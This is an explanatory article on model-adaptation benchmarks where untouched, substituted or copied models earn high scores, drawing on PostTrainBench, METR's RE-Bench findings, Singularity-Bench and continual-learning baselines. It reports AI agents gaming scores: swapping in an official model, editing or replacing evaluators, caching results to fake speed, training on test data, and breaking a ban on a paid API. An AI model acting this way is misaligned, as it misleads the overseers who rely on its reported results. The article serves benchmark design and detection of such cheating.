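# When a benchmark's top score does not show adaptation: submissions that leave the evaluated model untouched

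## What a score on a model-adaptation task is supposed to show

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training sets from data. Developers usually adapt an existing model to a new use rather than train a new one. They either train it further on examples of the new work or leave its weights unchanged and give it better instructions, notes or tools. A model-adaptation task tests this work. The candidate receives a model and some data, has a limited time to make the model better at something, and submits a result for scoring. The candidate may be a learning method that researchers are comparing with others. In many recent benchmarks (collections of tasks with a common scoring procedure), it is an AI agent, a language model that writes code, runs commands and works for hours without human direction.

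People normally take a high score on a model-adaptation task as evidence that the candidate adapted the model. Sometimes the model would have scored at least as well without any changes, so the score is not evidence of adaptation.

### The parts of a task

*RSI-Forge* (2026), which describes a way of turning published papers into research tasks for agents, gives a general list of parts: an objective, an interface that the solution must fit, a compute budget, a runnable starting solution, an automated evaluator and a separate test set for grading. (The initials RSI, which recur in the names of these projects, stand for recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that improve AI systems, themselves included.)

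One example is the RSI-Bench task *Train Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO so it generalizes off the training distribution*. The supplied model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, takes an image and a question and answers in text. The training data are about 68,000 images with counting questions and the correct counts. The agent may also test the model, but not train it, on two smaller datasets. It has eight hours on two graphics processors. It starts from a deliberately weak training script that uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to each question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The agent submits a folder with the trained model's complete weights, and no code or prompt.

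The verifier is the program that runs or reads a submission and computes its reward. Here it loads the weights in a clean container with no network connection, asks the model 5,000 questions from each of two test sets in a fixed wording, and accepts an answer only if the number matches exactly. The test sets are held out, meaning the agent could not see them while it worked. The metric is mean accuracy over the two sets, and the reward rises with it.

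The starting point for the reward depends on the frozen model, which is the model as the task supplied it, with no weights changed. Its score under the same conditions as a submission is the frozen control, and in the Qwen task that score earns a reward of 0. The reference solution, written by the task's authors, scores well above the frozen control. It proves that the task can be solved and helps the authors set thresholds. A submission that beats the reference earns still more. Other tasks use reward tiers, which are a few fixed reward levels, and a submission reaches each tier by passing a threshold on the metric.

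### From the score to the claim

The verifier in this example measures the accuracy of whatever model is in the folder at the end. People want to conclude from this score that the agent made Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct better at counting by training it. That conclusion could be false even if the measured accuracy is correct.

Suppose a school pays tutors according to their pupils' marks in a final exam. One pupil already knows the material and gets full marks, although the tutor does nothing all term. The mark is correct, but the school would be wrong to infer from it that the tutor taught well. More careful marking wouldn't help, because the school needs to find out what the pupil could do before the first lesson.

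Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, build that comparison into their notation. Their agents design training data for a fixed model, M₀. In round t an agent proposes data D and a configuration c, and a shared service trains a new version of the model from them:

M_t = Train(M₀, D_t; c_t)

At the end the agent picks one of its trained versions, M\*, and the evaluator computes two quantities:

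s = Eval(M\*)  and  Δ = s − Eval(M₀)

The final score is s, and the gain over the supplied model is Δ. If a model scores 0.80 both before and after the task, s is respectable but Δ is zero. *RSIGym* (2026) divides the gain by the largest gain possible. Its index on each benchmark is (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), where s₀ is the initial system's score and 1 is a perfect score. The index is 0 for an unchanged system and negative for one that got worse.

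Subtracting the starting score is necessary but not enough to show that M₀ was adapted. If an agent replaces M₀ with a stronger model from elsewhere, Δ is large and positive even though M₀ was never trained. Meng and colleagues prevent this by having agents submit data and settings, never weights, and by having the benchmark's own service train from M₀ every time. Without these rules, the same gain would be much weaker evidence of adaptation.

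A small gain may also be noise. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had eleven agents train GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model, to do better at programming tasks. The untrained model scored 0.384. Of the eight runs by agents built on open-weight models, seven gained between 0.008 and 0.058, which Zhou and colleagues considered within evaluation noise. Most of these runs had made few effective updates: some lost their changes to numerical rounding, and others failed to export the trained weights. The eighth run took 72 training steps and ended at 0.182, far below the untrained model. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much training changed the model. A model that scored slightly above 0.384 may have barely changed after a day of work, although training certainly changed the one that scored 0.182.

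Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a high score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. A top score on a model-adaptation task must therefore be out of reach for anyone who adapts nothing. When a shortcut makes such a score possible, they measure its effect as a "Mislead gap", G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They audited 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks and found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 in paired comparisons. This range is weak evidence of how common the fault is among adaptation tasks, because the benchmarks cover many kinds of agent work and a gap can be computed only when there is a comparison score. It does suggest that a shortcut can account for most of a score.

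Shao and colleagues point out that an invalid scoring path can produce a misleading score without any strategic behaviour, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from unearned passes that occur because the verifier was too weak. The neutral term "shortcut submission" therefore refers here to any submission that earns its score without the adaptation the task is meant to measure, whatever its maker intended.

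### Which adaptation the task means

Adaptation is a change in a model's behaviour learned from the task's data. In the narrow sense, only changes to the model's weights count. The broad sense also includes changes to the context (the text the model reads before it answers), a memory of earlier attempts, or the wrapper (the prompts, code and rules placed around the model).

Much current work is adaptation only in the broad sense. In *RSIAgent* (2026), an agent explores tasks related to its target, then attempts the target using a memory of what it has learned. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout exploration and evaluation. The comparison run uses the same wrapper (usually called a "harness" in the literature), so it is reasonable to attribute a difference in score to the memory. *RRSI* (2026) revises the wrapper around frozen models and, according to its limitations section, does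 not cover weight updates.

Task designers have to say which sense applies, because the same submission can be a success in one and a shortcut in the other. Suppose an agent studies a frozen model's mistakes on the supplied data and then writes a much better prompt for it. This is a good answer if the task is about adaptation in the broad sense, but it skips the work if the task is about training. Zhou and colleagues include both types of task in one benchmark. The rules of the reinforcement-learning task require the improvement to come from one family of training methods and prohibit even other kinds of training, such as imitation of worked examples. In the harness task, the agent writes only the wrapper, and the score is the average performance of three given models inside it.

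A prompt can improve the score even if the agent would have written the same words without opening the data. Nothing in such a prompt was learned from the task, so by the definition above it is not adaptation. Evaluators can rarely tell from the finished text whether a prompt was learned from the task. Task designers who care about the difference do better to prevent candidates from changing the prompt. The Qwen task does this with fixed wording, and *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) does it to isolate gains made "through training alone".

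RSI-Bench states whether the object of each task is a method, a set of model weights or a harness. Its *Design an Agent Harness for Terminal Tasks* is the reverse of the Qwen task. The agent gets a working harness and a model that can be called only through a proxy. It may rewrite the whole harness, but the rules require it to leave the model unchanged, and calling any other model directly voids the run. The verifier then runs the harness with the model on 20 hidden command-line tasks.

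The untouched harness is the equivalent of the frozen control in such a task. It solves 0.30 of the hidden tasks, which earns a reward of 0. Five published runs with the same model reached 0.40, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. Above the starting point, the reward is the share of the available improvement, so 0.40 earns (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. Any score at or below the starting point earns 0, so an agent that ruined the harness would get the same reward as one that never opened it. One hidden task is worth 0.05, so the best runs solved only two more tasks than the original harness. Scores also vary between runs, and one unchanged version scored 0.50 and then 0.30 on the ten visible tasks. Still, any real gain must come from the harness, because nothing else could change. RSI-Bench's *Cross-dataset single-cell type annotation* is similar in that the agent has to label cells with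 the help of a supplied biological model that it may run but not train.

Submitting the original model is a fault only when the task was about training.

### Four kinds of failure

Where adaptation was the point, a score can fail to show it in four ways.

1. The candidate submits the frozen model as it is. This may happen openly, or because training failed and the agent fell back on what it had, or because the export step wrote out the old weights. If the frozen control is already high, the submission does well.
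2. Another model, or a saved copy of one that somebody trained earlier, takes the place of the supplied model. In the school, an older sibling sits the exam. Checking the architecture does not catch this, since two models of identical design can hold quite different weights.
3. A constant, a lookup or a fixed rule answers, and no model is consulted. If 70% of the test questions have the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 70%.
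4. The candidate manipulates the verifier itself, for instance by editing the scoring code, which is a problem of computer security and lies outside the subject here.

Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to discover an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best solution, with 60 comparisons, was already public. The agent wrote it out and received a reward of 1.0, though the record of its work showed no search. The network was correct, but the score did not show whether the agent could discover one.

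Fixed answers are also a concern when the rules freeze the model. In RSI-Bench's terminal task, a run fails if the harness calls the model on fewer than three of the tasks. A harness that solved everything with prepared scripts would involve no adaptation in either sense, because no model's behaviour would have changed. To check whether a verifier gives credit for fixed answers, benchmark authors can test it with a null submission, which is deliberately trivial, such as an empty file or a constant answer.

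The same division appears in tasks with a different aim. In *CompressionBench* (2026), agents shrink a language model to fit a storage limit. All output has to come from the submitted weights, and reviewers look for external weights, hard-coded outputs and manipulated measurements. They have less need to check for an untouched model, since an uncompressed one would presumably exceed the storage limit. Tasks that require only a better score, and no measurable change to the model, lack that protection.

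### Score inversion and ties

Let F be the best score of any submission that does not adapt the evaluated model, and A the best score of any submission that does, on the same metric, where higher is better. F includes submissions that use the frozen model, a replacement model or fixed answers, provided the verifier accepts them. It excludes submissions that manipulate the verifier, since they could get any score.

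If F > A, the task has a score inversion, meaning that a submission without adaptation outscores every real attempt at adaptation. Ranking by score then gives the wrong order at the top, and an agent maximizing reward does best by leaving the model unchanged. F − A is the same kind of subtraction as the Mislead gap, with the best honest score subtracted from the best shortcut score.

If F = A and both are at the maximum, the scores give no information about adaptation, because the model gets a perfect score with or without it. In the school example, the exam is so easy that every pupil gets full marks, tutored or not. If F and A are equal but below the maximum, a better training method might still raise A above F. Reward tiers can also create a tie between different scores. If the top threshold is 0.70, a frozen model at 0.71 and a trained one at 0.94 receive the same reward.

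The comparison is between the best score without adaptation (F) and the best score with it (A), so one bad training run does not make an inversion. In Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement-learning task, the run that ended at 0.182 scored well below the untrained model's 0.384, but a training recipe built by human experts reached 0.539. If the untrained model is the best submission without adaptation, F is 0.384 and A is at least 0.539, so there is no inversion.

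F and A both depend on the rules and on who has tried the task so far. If the rules let candidates swap the model, F can rise to the score of the best public model that fits the interface, and a task with a large margin over its frozen control may turn out to be inverted. A can also rise if someone finds a training method that earlier candidates missed. An inversion in the published results may therefore mean that the task rewards the wrong thing, or only that the budget was too small or the attempts too weak for training to help, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine which.

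## Agent benchmarks: replaced models, copied weights and training that did worse than none

Readers can often tell a rewarded shortcut from weak training if they have an account of what the agent did during the run. Four sets of results from 2025 and 2026 include one. In two of them, agents submitted weights that the required training had not produced. In the other two, agents trained the model as required, but it scored lower than a model without that training. No published figure shows a shortcut earning the maximum reward, although one kind would have scored more than twice the best honest result if nobody had checked.

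### A better model one download away

PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model, which is a language model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The agent has to make it good at one target benchmark. There are four base models, the largest with about 4 billion weights, and seven targets, and each of the 28 pairings is a separate run. The agent has ten hours, one H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) and open internet access, but no starting code or training data. When the agent finishes, PostTrainBench tests whatever model is in a folder called final_model.

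The developers of all four base models also publish instruction-tuned versions, which are the same models after professional training that can take thousands of processor hours. The names are almost identical. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base is called Qwen3-1.7B. An agent with internet access can skip the training by copying the instruction-tuned model into the folder, which takes a single download and gives it a submission of the right size and design.

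Rank and colleagues forbid this. They instruct the agent to train only the supplied model and submit one of its own fine-tuned versions, and they count downloading an instruction-tuned version as a violation. In their March 2026 results, the official instruction-tuned models average 51.1% and the base models 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, averages 23.2%. If the task accepted any model that fits the folder, F, the best score without adaptation, would be at least 51.1%, while A, the best score with adaptation, would be 23.2%. With the ban, F is 7.5%, which is below A. These agents are older than those in Singularity-Bench, so 23.2% should be read as an early 2026 result and not as the limit for current agents.

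The averages do not count every target equally. Target i gets the weight

w_i = 1 / (s_i^instruct − s_i^base),

rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. A target therefore counts for more if official tuning improves it less. One consequence is that each of the seven contributes the same amount, about 6.2 points, to the 43.6-point gap between the base models and the official ones.

| Target | Base model | Base model with worked examples in the prompt | Best agent | Official instruction-tuned model |
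|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
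| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The models in the column with worked examples are also frozen. Rank and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt and removed the chat template, the fixed markup that the benchmark normally places around each question. These changes alone raise the average to 18.1%, higher than 16 of the 22 agent configurations they tested. The best agent averages 5.1 points more than the frozen models, and tool calling alone contributes 5.5 points to that difference. The frozen models outscore the best agent on four of the other six targets, though always by less than one standard deviation across the agent's runs.

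Because an agent cannot submit a prompt or change the template, this is not an inversion in the task, but it does affect what a gain over 7.5% means. Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and they expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. A score in that range is evidence of training, but much of what the model learned may be a format that a few examples in the prompt could also have shown it.

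Swapping in the official model would not always give the best score. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calling, where Google's instruction-tuned version reaches 67%. Another run trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The official models have to be good at many things, while the agent had only one target to train for.

### What the judge reads and what a flag costs

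The ban is partly a response to early trials with simpler instructions, in which a Claude agent downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base one, and a Codex agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added a judge.

The judge is a second AI agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, that reads the code from the finished run. Its prompt refers to the code's author as a student. The judge gives separate verdicts on whether the code trained on test data and whether it used a disallowed model. The student may download other models to inspect or run them, and may continue training from their own earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The student may not fine-tune a model that somebody else derived, or store one in final_model. The second verdict therefore depends on where the weights came from, which can't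 be determined by testing the final model's accuracy.

Among the agents that Rank and colleagues added later, the judge found one substitution. Kimi K2.5 tried several times to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B-Base but got only garbled output. It then submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B and wrote in a script comment that "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". That comment made the substitution easy to detect. A judge that reads code has much less evidence if the agent leaves no trace of the download, so there may be more substitutions than the one it found. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may produce both false positives and false negatives.

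Training on test data was far more common, with 23 flags across five agents, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. This also inflates the score, but the agent did change the model's weights, so the reward was not earned by an unadapted model. One run by Gemini 3 Pro falls between the categories. The agent noticed that it had trained SmolLM3-3B with a different chat template from the one the benchmark applies, so it relabelled the model's configuration as a Qwen2 model to make the evaluation script pick the template used in training. The agent had trained the weights itself, but part of the score then came from a change to the wrapper, which the benchmark was supposed to hold fixed. The agent reported the relabelling in its final message.

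Every flagged run receives the base model's score. This is sensible because the run has shown no legitimate gain, and an agent that returned the model untouched would get the same score. Kimi K2.5's swap therefore received only the base model's score. Without the judge, it would have received the official Qwen3-1.7B's score on that target. The official models' averages range from 29% to 87% across the seven targets, so the swap would have scored high for this benchmark, though below 100%.

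As a deterrent the rule is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent swaps the model in every run and the judge catches a share p of the swaps. Its expected average is

E = 7.5p + 51.1(1 − p).

The best agent's honest score of 23.2 beats the expected score from swapping only if the judge catches more than 64% of swaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 9.9 with honest work, so the judge would have to catch about 94% of swaps for honest work to be the better choice at that level. An agent whose training leaves the model below 7.5 scores higher by swapping even if the judge catches every case, because a flagged run still gets 7.5. Giving flagged runs zero would lower the first two thresholds to about 55% and 81%. But an honest agent flagged by mistake would then lose more points, so the choice depends on how often the judge is wrong.

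The reset also makes low scores harder to interpret. GLM 4.7's averages equal the base models' to the decimal on five of the seven targets. Either untouched models or flagged runs would produce that pattern. Runs that ended without usable weights may look the same. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended that way, and its overall average was 7.4. A benchmark that resets scores should publish the reason for each reset next to the score.

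### Loading the result of a training run

When a task rewards speed, an agent can also copy weights instead of training. The main evidence is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The post covers several tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems on which METR compares agents with human experts. In one of them, *Optimize LLM Foundry*, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights essentially the same.

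*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, an independent follow-up, describes an obvious weak point in *Optimize LLM Foundry*. The scorer times the script and checks that the new weights match the baseline weights within a tolerance. A script can therefore skip the training and pass the check by copying the baseline weights. Inspecting the submitted weights would not expose the shortcut, because they are the correct weights.

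In terms of F and A, the metric itself creates the inversion. Loading a file takes less time than any training run that could have produced its contents, so a copied result beats every honest solution. No training method can overtake the copy, whereas in PostTrainBench better training methods overtook the official model on some targets. Only a scorer that determines whether training took place can correct the ranking here.

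METR found reward hacking in all 21 runs of this task by an early version of OpenAI's o3. According to METR's post, the agent computed the answer in advance and cached it, which made the script appear very fast. Since the answer in this task is a set of fine-tuned weights, the agent almost certainly used saved weights instead of training during the timed run. This is an inference from the task's design, as METR's description does not mention weights. It also does not explain where the cached result came from. The agent may have copied the baseline and trained nothing, or it may have first run the slow script and saved the output. In the second case, the model was fine-tuned outside the timed run, and the false claim is about speed.

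The figure of 21 out of 21 counts all runs that contained such behaviour, whether or not they profited from it. METR first looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the affected tasks and found many attempts that had failed. It gives no scores for these 21 runs, so they don't show whether the shortcut earned the best possible result. A timing score also has no obvious maximum, other than the score for a script that takes no time to run.

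METR excludes successful hacks from its reported capability results, whereas Rank and colleagues replace their scores with the base model's. Exclusion keeps false gains out of the average, but it may leave few or no clean runs to measure when every run contains a hack.

Agents also hacked the other RE-Bench tasks, but less often. METR counted 39 hacks in 128 runs across the suite (30%), and the rate falls to 17% without *Optimize LLM Foundry*. On HCAST, a larger METR suite of software tasks, it counted 8 in 1,087 runs. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to get around and may have given them the idea. Greater difficulty and different scaffolding are other possible reasons. Unlike the cached answer, several of these hacks tampered with the scorer itself, for example by replacing the evaluator with one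 that always returns a perfect result.

Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. METR ran o3 on this task 20 times with each of five prompts and checked whether its first response contained a plan to hack. It did in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. It was lowest, at 70%, with a request not to reward hack and with a story about Alzheimer's research that would depend on the result. With 20 runs per prompt, 70% and 80% differ by two runs. The follow-up study, also on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, was meant to test both the high rate and the effect of prompts. It used METR's public version of the task with default model settings, and only a language-model judge to detect hacks.

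### Honest training that lost to the starting model

An unadapted model can also outscore a trained one without any trick. Meng and colleagues report an exploratory run, separate from their main comparison, in which an agent driven by Kimi K2.6 designed training data for Kimi K2.6 itself. The score was the share of a fixed set of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, that the trained model solved. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The agent used 12.3 hours of its 20-hour limit and about $739 of its $2,000 budget.

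| Attempt | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 recorded solutions, 1,000 steps planned at a high learning rate | none (stopped at step 679) |
| 2 | The same recipe with 200 steps | 8% |
| 3 | 300 short solutions from another collection | 10% |
| 4 | Longer versions of those solutions, with a lower learning rate and a smaller adapter | 21% |
| 5 | Ten tasks that the unadapted model had solved by itself | 16% |
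| 6 | One example of 39 tokens, one step, negligible learning rate | 22% |
| 7 | 300 solutions again, in a corrected format | 21% |
| No training | | 33% |

Some of the early damage came from a bug in the agent's conversion program, which dropped the results of every command. The model was therefore learning from conversations with half of the exchange missing. The agent discovered this after attempt 2. Later data were better, and the score rose from 8% to 21%, so without its last row the table looks like the record of a successful research project.

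In attempt 6, the agent tested whether training itself was doing the harm by making an adapter that changed almost nothing. That adapter scored 22%, the highest of the six, and the agent selected it. Under the definition used here, it is a shortcut submission because its score did not come from learning, but it brought no advantage, since the frozen model scored 11 points higher. Agents had to pick one of their trained checkpoints, so they could not return the model without an adapter. The benchmark's rule against submitting weights does not exclude a training run that leaves the model almost unchanged.

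The 11-point gap between attempt 6 and the frozen model is surprising because the two models are nearly identical. Chance may account for part of it. If the two results were independent samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, which makes an 11-point gap unusual but not extraordinary. A similar gap appeared in the main comparison, where one checkpoint scored 64% when an agent selected it and 52% in the official evaluation on the same set of science questions. The 33% may also come from slightly different conditions, such as another way of serving the model. If an unchanged model scores 33% in this setup, attempts 4 and 7 made it clearly worse, but if it scores about 22%, they merely failed to help.

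Meng and colleagues think the likely reason for the failure is that Kimi K2.6 was already a capable instruction-tuned model and the agent was not good enough to find data that would improve it. This fits their main comparison, where the target was a base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and 20 of 24 trained versions beat it, in one case by 46% to 12%. Two of the other four scored 56% and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions where the base model already scored 61%. The remaining two fell short by one and two points on a benchmark of 100 tasks, which is too little to interpret.

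Singularity-Bench has a similar result in its mid-training task, and the control is easy to misread. Mid-training is further training on selected data, between a model's general training and its final tuning. The agents had 12 hours on four GB300 processors to prepare Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, for reinforcement learning. They could choose training data from about 700 billion tokens of text. The verifier then put every submitted checkpoint through the same five hours of reinforcement learning and measured its mean accuracy on mathematics, programming and science questions.

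Zhou and colleagues took Llama-3.2-1B without any mid-training, ran the same reinforcement learning on it and got 0.095. This control is not quite a frozen model, but it is the right comparison because an agent would have got the same score by returning the model untouched. Four of the 11 agents did worse, with 0.091, 0.051, 0.045 and 0.039. The first of these is indistinguishable from the control, and the other three are significantly below it. The best agent reached 0.319 and a published human recipe 0.175, so good mid-training still beat none on this task.

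All four agents trained the model, but three used less than 0.7 billion tokens, while the six highest-scoring agents used 5.9 to 13.2 billion. Zhou and colleagues trace the weakest results mainly to the form of the answers. Some checkpoints had learned to imitate long chains of reasoning without learning to finish them, and an answer that runs past 16,384 tokens scores zero. One of these checkpoints reached that limit on 78% of the mathematics answers. Another had been trained mostly on complete programs that read typed input, and it never produced a code block that the programming test could grade. The short reinforcement-learning stage could not correct these problems.

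It takes little to beat a badly trained model in this task. The control scored 0.283 on the science test, the highest of any run, but its overall score, the mean of three tests, was 0.095, so it must have scored almost nothing on the other two. The science questions have four options, so a model that always chose the same letter could expect 0.25 on that test and about 0.083 overall. Three of the agents scored lower than that after hours of training. A score below the control's mostly means that the model no longer answers in time.

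None of these four runs was a shortcut, but Zhou and colleagues also staged one. In a security exercise, they instructed models to attack the benchmark. One attack used the base model with a tiny change to its weights, a false account of the training and an attempt to manipulate the judge. It got past a widely used evaluation framework with a language-model judge, but not the team's own hardened version. Its reward would presumably have been close to the control's 0.095, well below the top score. That would still add to the benchmark's overall index, which divides each score by the human result without first subtracting the control. An untouched Llama would get 0.095/0.175, or 54% of the human credit for the task, compared with 22% for the weakest honest agent.

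### How deliberate the substitutions were

Intent is clearest where the agent wrote down its reasons. Kimi K2.5 knowingly submitted somebody else's model, but only after its own training had failed. In another PostTrainBench run, a Claude agent noticed that the official Qwen3-1.7B was good at calling tools, reread its instructions and went back to the base model. After o3 planned a hack on a different RE-Bench task, METR asked it ten times whether the hack matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

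Other violations look more like forgetting. One GPT-5.1 Codex Max agent in PostTrainBench acknowledged early on that it must not use OpenAI's paid interface to generate training data. More than four hours later, after several failed training runs, it generated data that way anyway. By then the restriction was probably no longer in the text it could read. An agent could forget a ban on using other models in the same way.

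Whether an agent forgot the rule or remembered it and broke it anyway matters little for scoring but more for prevention. Repeating the rule late in a long run might help an agent that has forgotten it, but METR's prompt experiment gives little reason to expect a reminder to stop an agent that remembers it. Preventing those violations requires limits on what the agent can submit.

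## Learning research: unadapted baselines that match or beat adaptive methods

Outside agent benchmarks, researchers comparing learning methods have repeatedly found that simple baselines that adapt little or not at all score as well as methods designed to adapt. In some cases, the metric rewarded something other than adaptation. In others, the metric was sound, but the adaptive methods were weak or the comparison stopped too early.

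### Predicting the next label without the image

Continual learning is the study of models that keep learning as new data arrive. In the online version, a model receives a long stream of examples and has to adapt as the stream changes. Researchers usually measure this with online accuracy. The model predicts the label of the next example, the evaluator records whether the prediction was right, and the model then trains on that example and its true label. After t predictions, online accuracy is

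A_t = ((t − 1)·A_{t−1} + a_t) / t,

where a_t is 1 if the latest prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the share of correct predictions so far. The model has never seen an example before it predicts the label, so the measure looks safe from memorization.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested the measure with a "blind classifier", which receives no images and predicts the most common label among the last K examples. They ran it on two streams of photographs ordered by their real timestamps. CGLM has about 460,000 photographs of landmarks in 10,788 classes. CLOC has 39 million photographs, and the task is to identify where each was taken, with a little over 700 possible answers.

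On CGLM, the blind classifier scored 50% by repeating the last label, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, its best score was 17%, with K = 10, compared with 2% for random guessing. This is probably because people upload several photographs of the same place together, so the label of one photograph is a good guess for the next.

A stream of ten photographs of three landmarks shows how this works. The rule always repeats an earlier label. In the third column, it repeats the previous label. In the last column, it has to predict further ahead, so the newest label it can use is four places back.

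| Photograph | True label | Guess from the previous label | Online accuracy so far | Guess from four places back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arch | none (wrong) | 0.00 | |
| 2 | Arch | Arch (right) | 0.50 | |
| 3 | Arch | Arch (right) | 0.67 | |
| 4 | Bridge | Arch (wrong) | 0.50 | |
| 5 | Bridge | Bridge (right) | 0.60 | Arch (wrong) |
| 6 | Arch | Bridge (wrong) | 0.50 | Arch (right) |
| 7 | Arch | Arch (right) | 0.57 | Arch (right) |
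| 8 | Castle | Arch (wrong) | 0.50 | Bridge (wrong) |
| 9 | Castle | Castle (right) | 0.56 | Bridge (wrong) |
| 10 | Castle | Castle (right) | 0.60 | Arch (wrong) |

The rule gets 6 of 10 right when it predicts the next photograph, going wrong only at the start and whenever the landmark changes. When it predicts further ahead, it gets 2 of 6, which is what random guessing among three landmarks would give. A classifier that looks at the photographs and recognizes half of them would score about 0.50 on either test, so it would rank below the rule on online accuracy but above it on the test further ahead.

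Hammoud and colleagues propose the second kind of test and call it near-future accuracy. The model trains on the stream up to example t, and the evaluator tests it on example t + 1 + S instead of t + 1 (S is 3 in the table). They choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing, which is 256 for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. A larger shift would also remove the blind classifier's advantage, but the test photographs would come from later in the stream, which may have changed for other reasons.

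Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt to test whether a neural network could exploit the same pattern. It keeps a pretrained image network frozen and trains only the last layer, always on the most recent examples. OverAdapt reached 82% online accuracy on CGLM, over 30 points more than the best existing method they tested, but at the end of the stream its accuracy on test photographs from the whole stream was only 5%. A network that trained on a random selection of everything it had seen reached 34% online accuracy and 42% on the whole-stream test. When the researchers measured near-future accuracy instead of online accuracy, networks that trained only on recent examples scored about 70 points lower on CGLM, while those that trained on random selections scored about the same as before and now ranked higher.

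OverAdapt did update its weights on the task's data, but it mostly learned which labels had appeared recently. The problem with online accuracy therefore extends beyond the blind classifier, since a method can train throughout the stream and still get most of its score from the order of the labels.

### Frozen features and class averages

Even when measured by near-future accuracy, the best method on CGLM under a tight computing budget trained no network and scored 29%. It stores each image's features (the numbers a pretrained network computes from it) and gives a new image the label of its nearest neighbours. Hammoud and colleagues argue that a continual learning method has to beat this one to be useful.

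Other researchers had already found the same in class-incremental learning, where a model receives new classes in successive groups and must tell all of them apart at the end. Training on each new group tends to destroy what the network learned about earlier ones, and many published methods try to prevent this. The nearest-class-mean classifier avoids the problem. It passes the training images of class k through a frozen network f and averages their features:

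μ_k = (1/n_k) Σ f(x)

A new image gets the label of the class whose average is closest to the image's features. Since f never changes, adding a class doesn't affect the averages of earlier classes, and the order in which classes arrive doesn't matter.

*Simpler is Better* (Pelosin, 2022) proposed a baseline of this type that updates no parameters and needs only kilobytes of memory. Later in 2022, *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* reported 83.70% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with the classes introduced in ten groups. This beat most of the leading methods, which all started from the same pretrained network. SimpleCIL (2023) is another classifier of this kind, and *Steering Prototypes with Prompt-tuning for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning* (2023) includes one as a training-free baseline.

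These baselines are unadapted only in the sense that they leave the network unchanged. They still learn from the task, because they use its examples to compute an average for each class. If a method changes the network during the task and scores below 83.70%, its score is no evidence that the changes helped. Most of the score came from the pretraining.

Later work has mostly made the frozen baseline stronger. *RanPAC* (2023) describes classifiers that use the covariance of the features as well as their averages, so that distances account for which features vary a lot and which vary together. With pretrained networks, these classifiers consistently beat those that use only averages. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that projecting the features into a space with more dimensions can make classes easier to separate.

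The results are more mixed when the competing method also uses frozen features. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compares class averages with DSDM, a dedicated method that uses the same feature extractor. The averages were slightly better on one dataset, worse on a second and much better on a third. The paper also tries to construct a case in which a pretrained extractor makes correct classification impossible. If the features leave out the detail that distinguishes two classes, averaging them cannot recover it, and the network itself has to change.

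### How long the comparison runs

Test-time adaptation is a harder setting because the model gets no labels. A classifier trained on clean photographs is given noisy, blurred or foggy ones, and it updates itself while it makes predictions. The best-known method, Tent, updates the model to make its predictions more confident. This helps when most of the predictions are right, but when many are wrong, the model becomes more confident in its mistakes and further training reinforces them.

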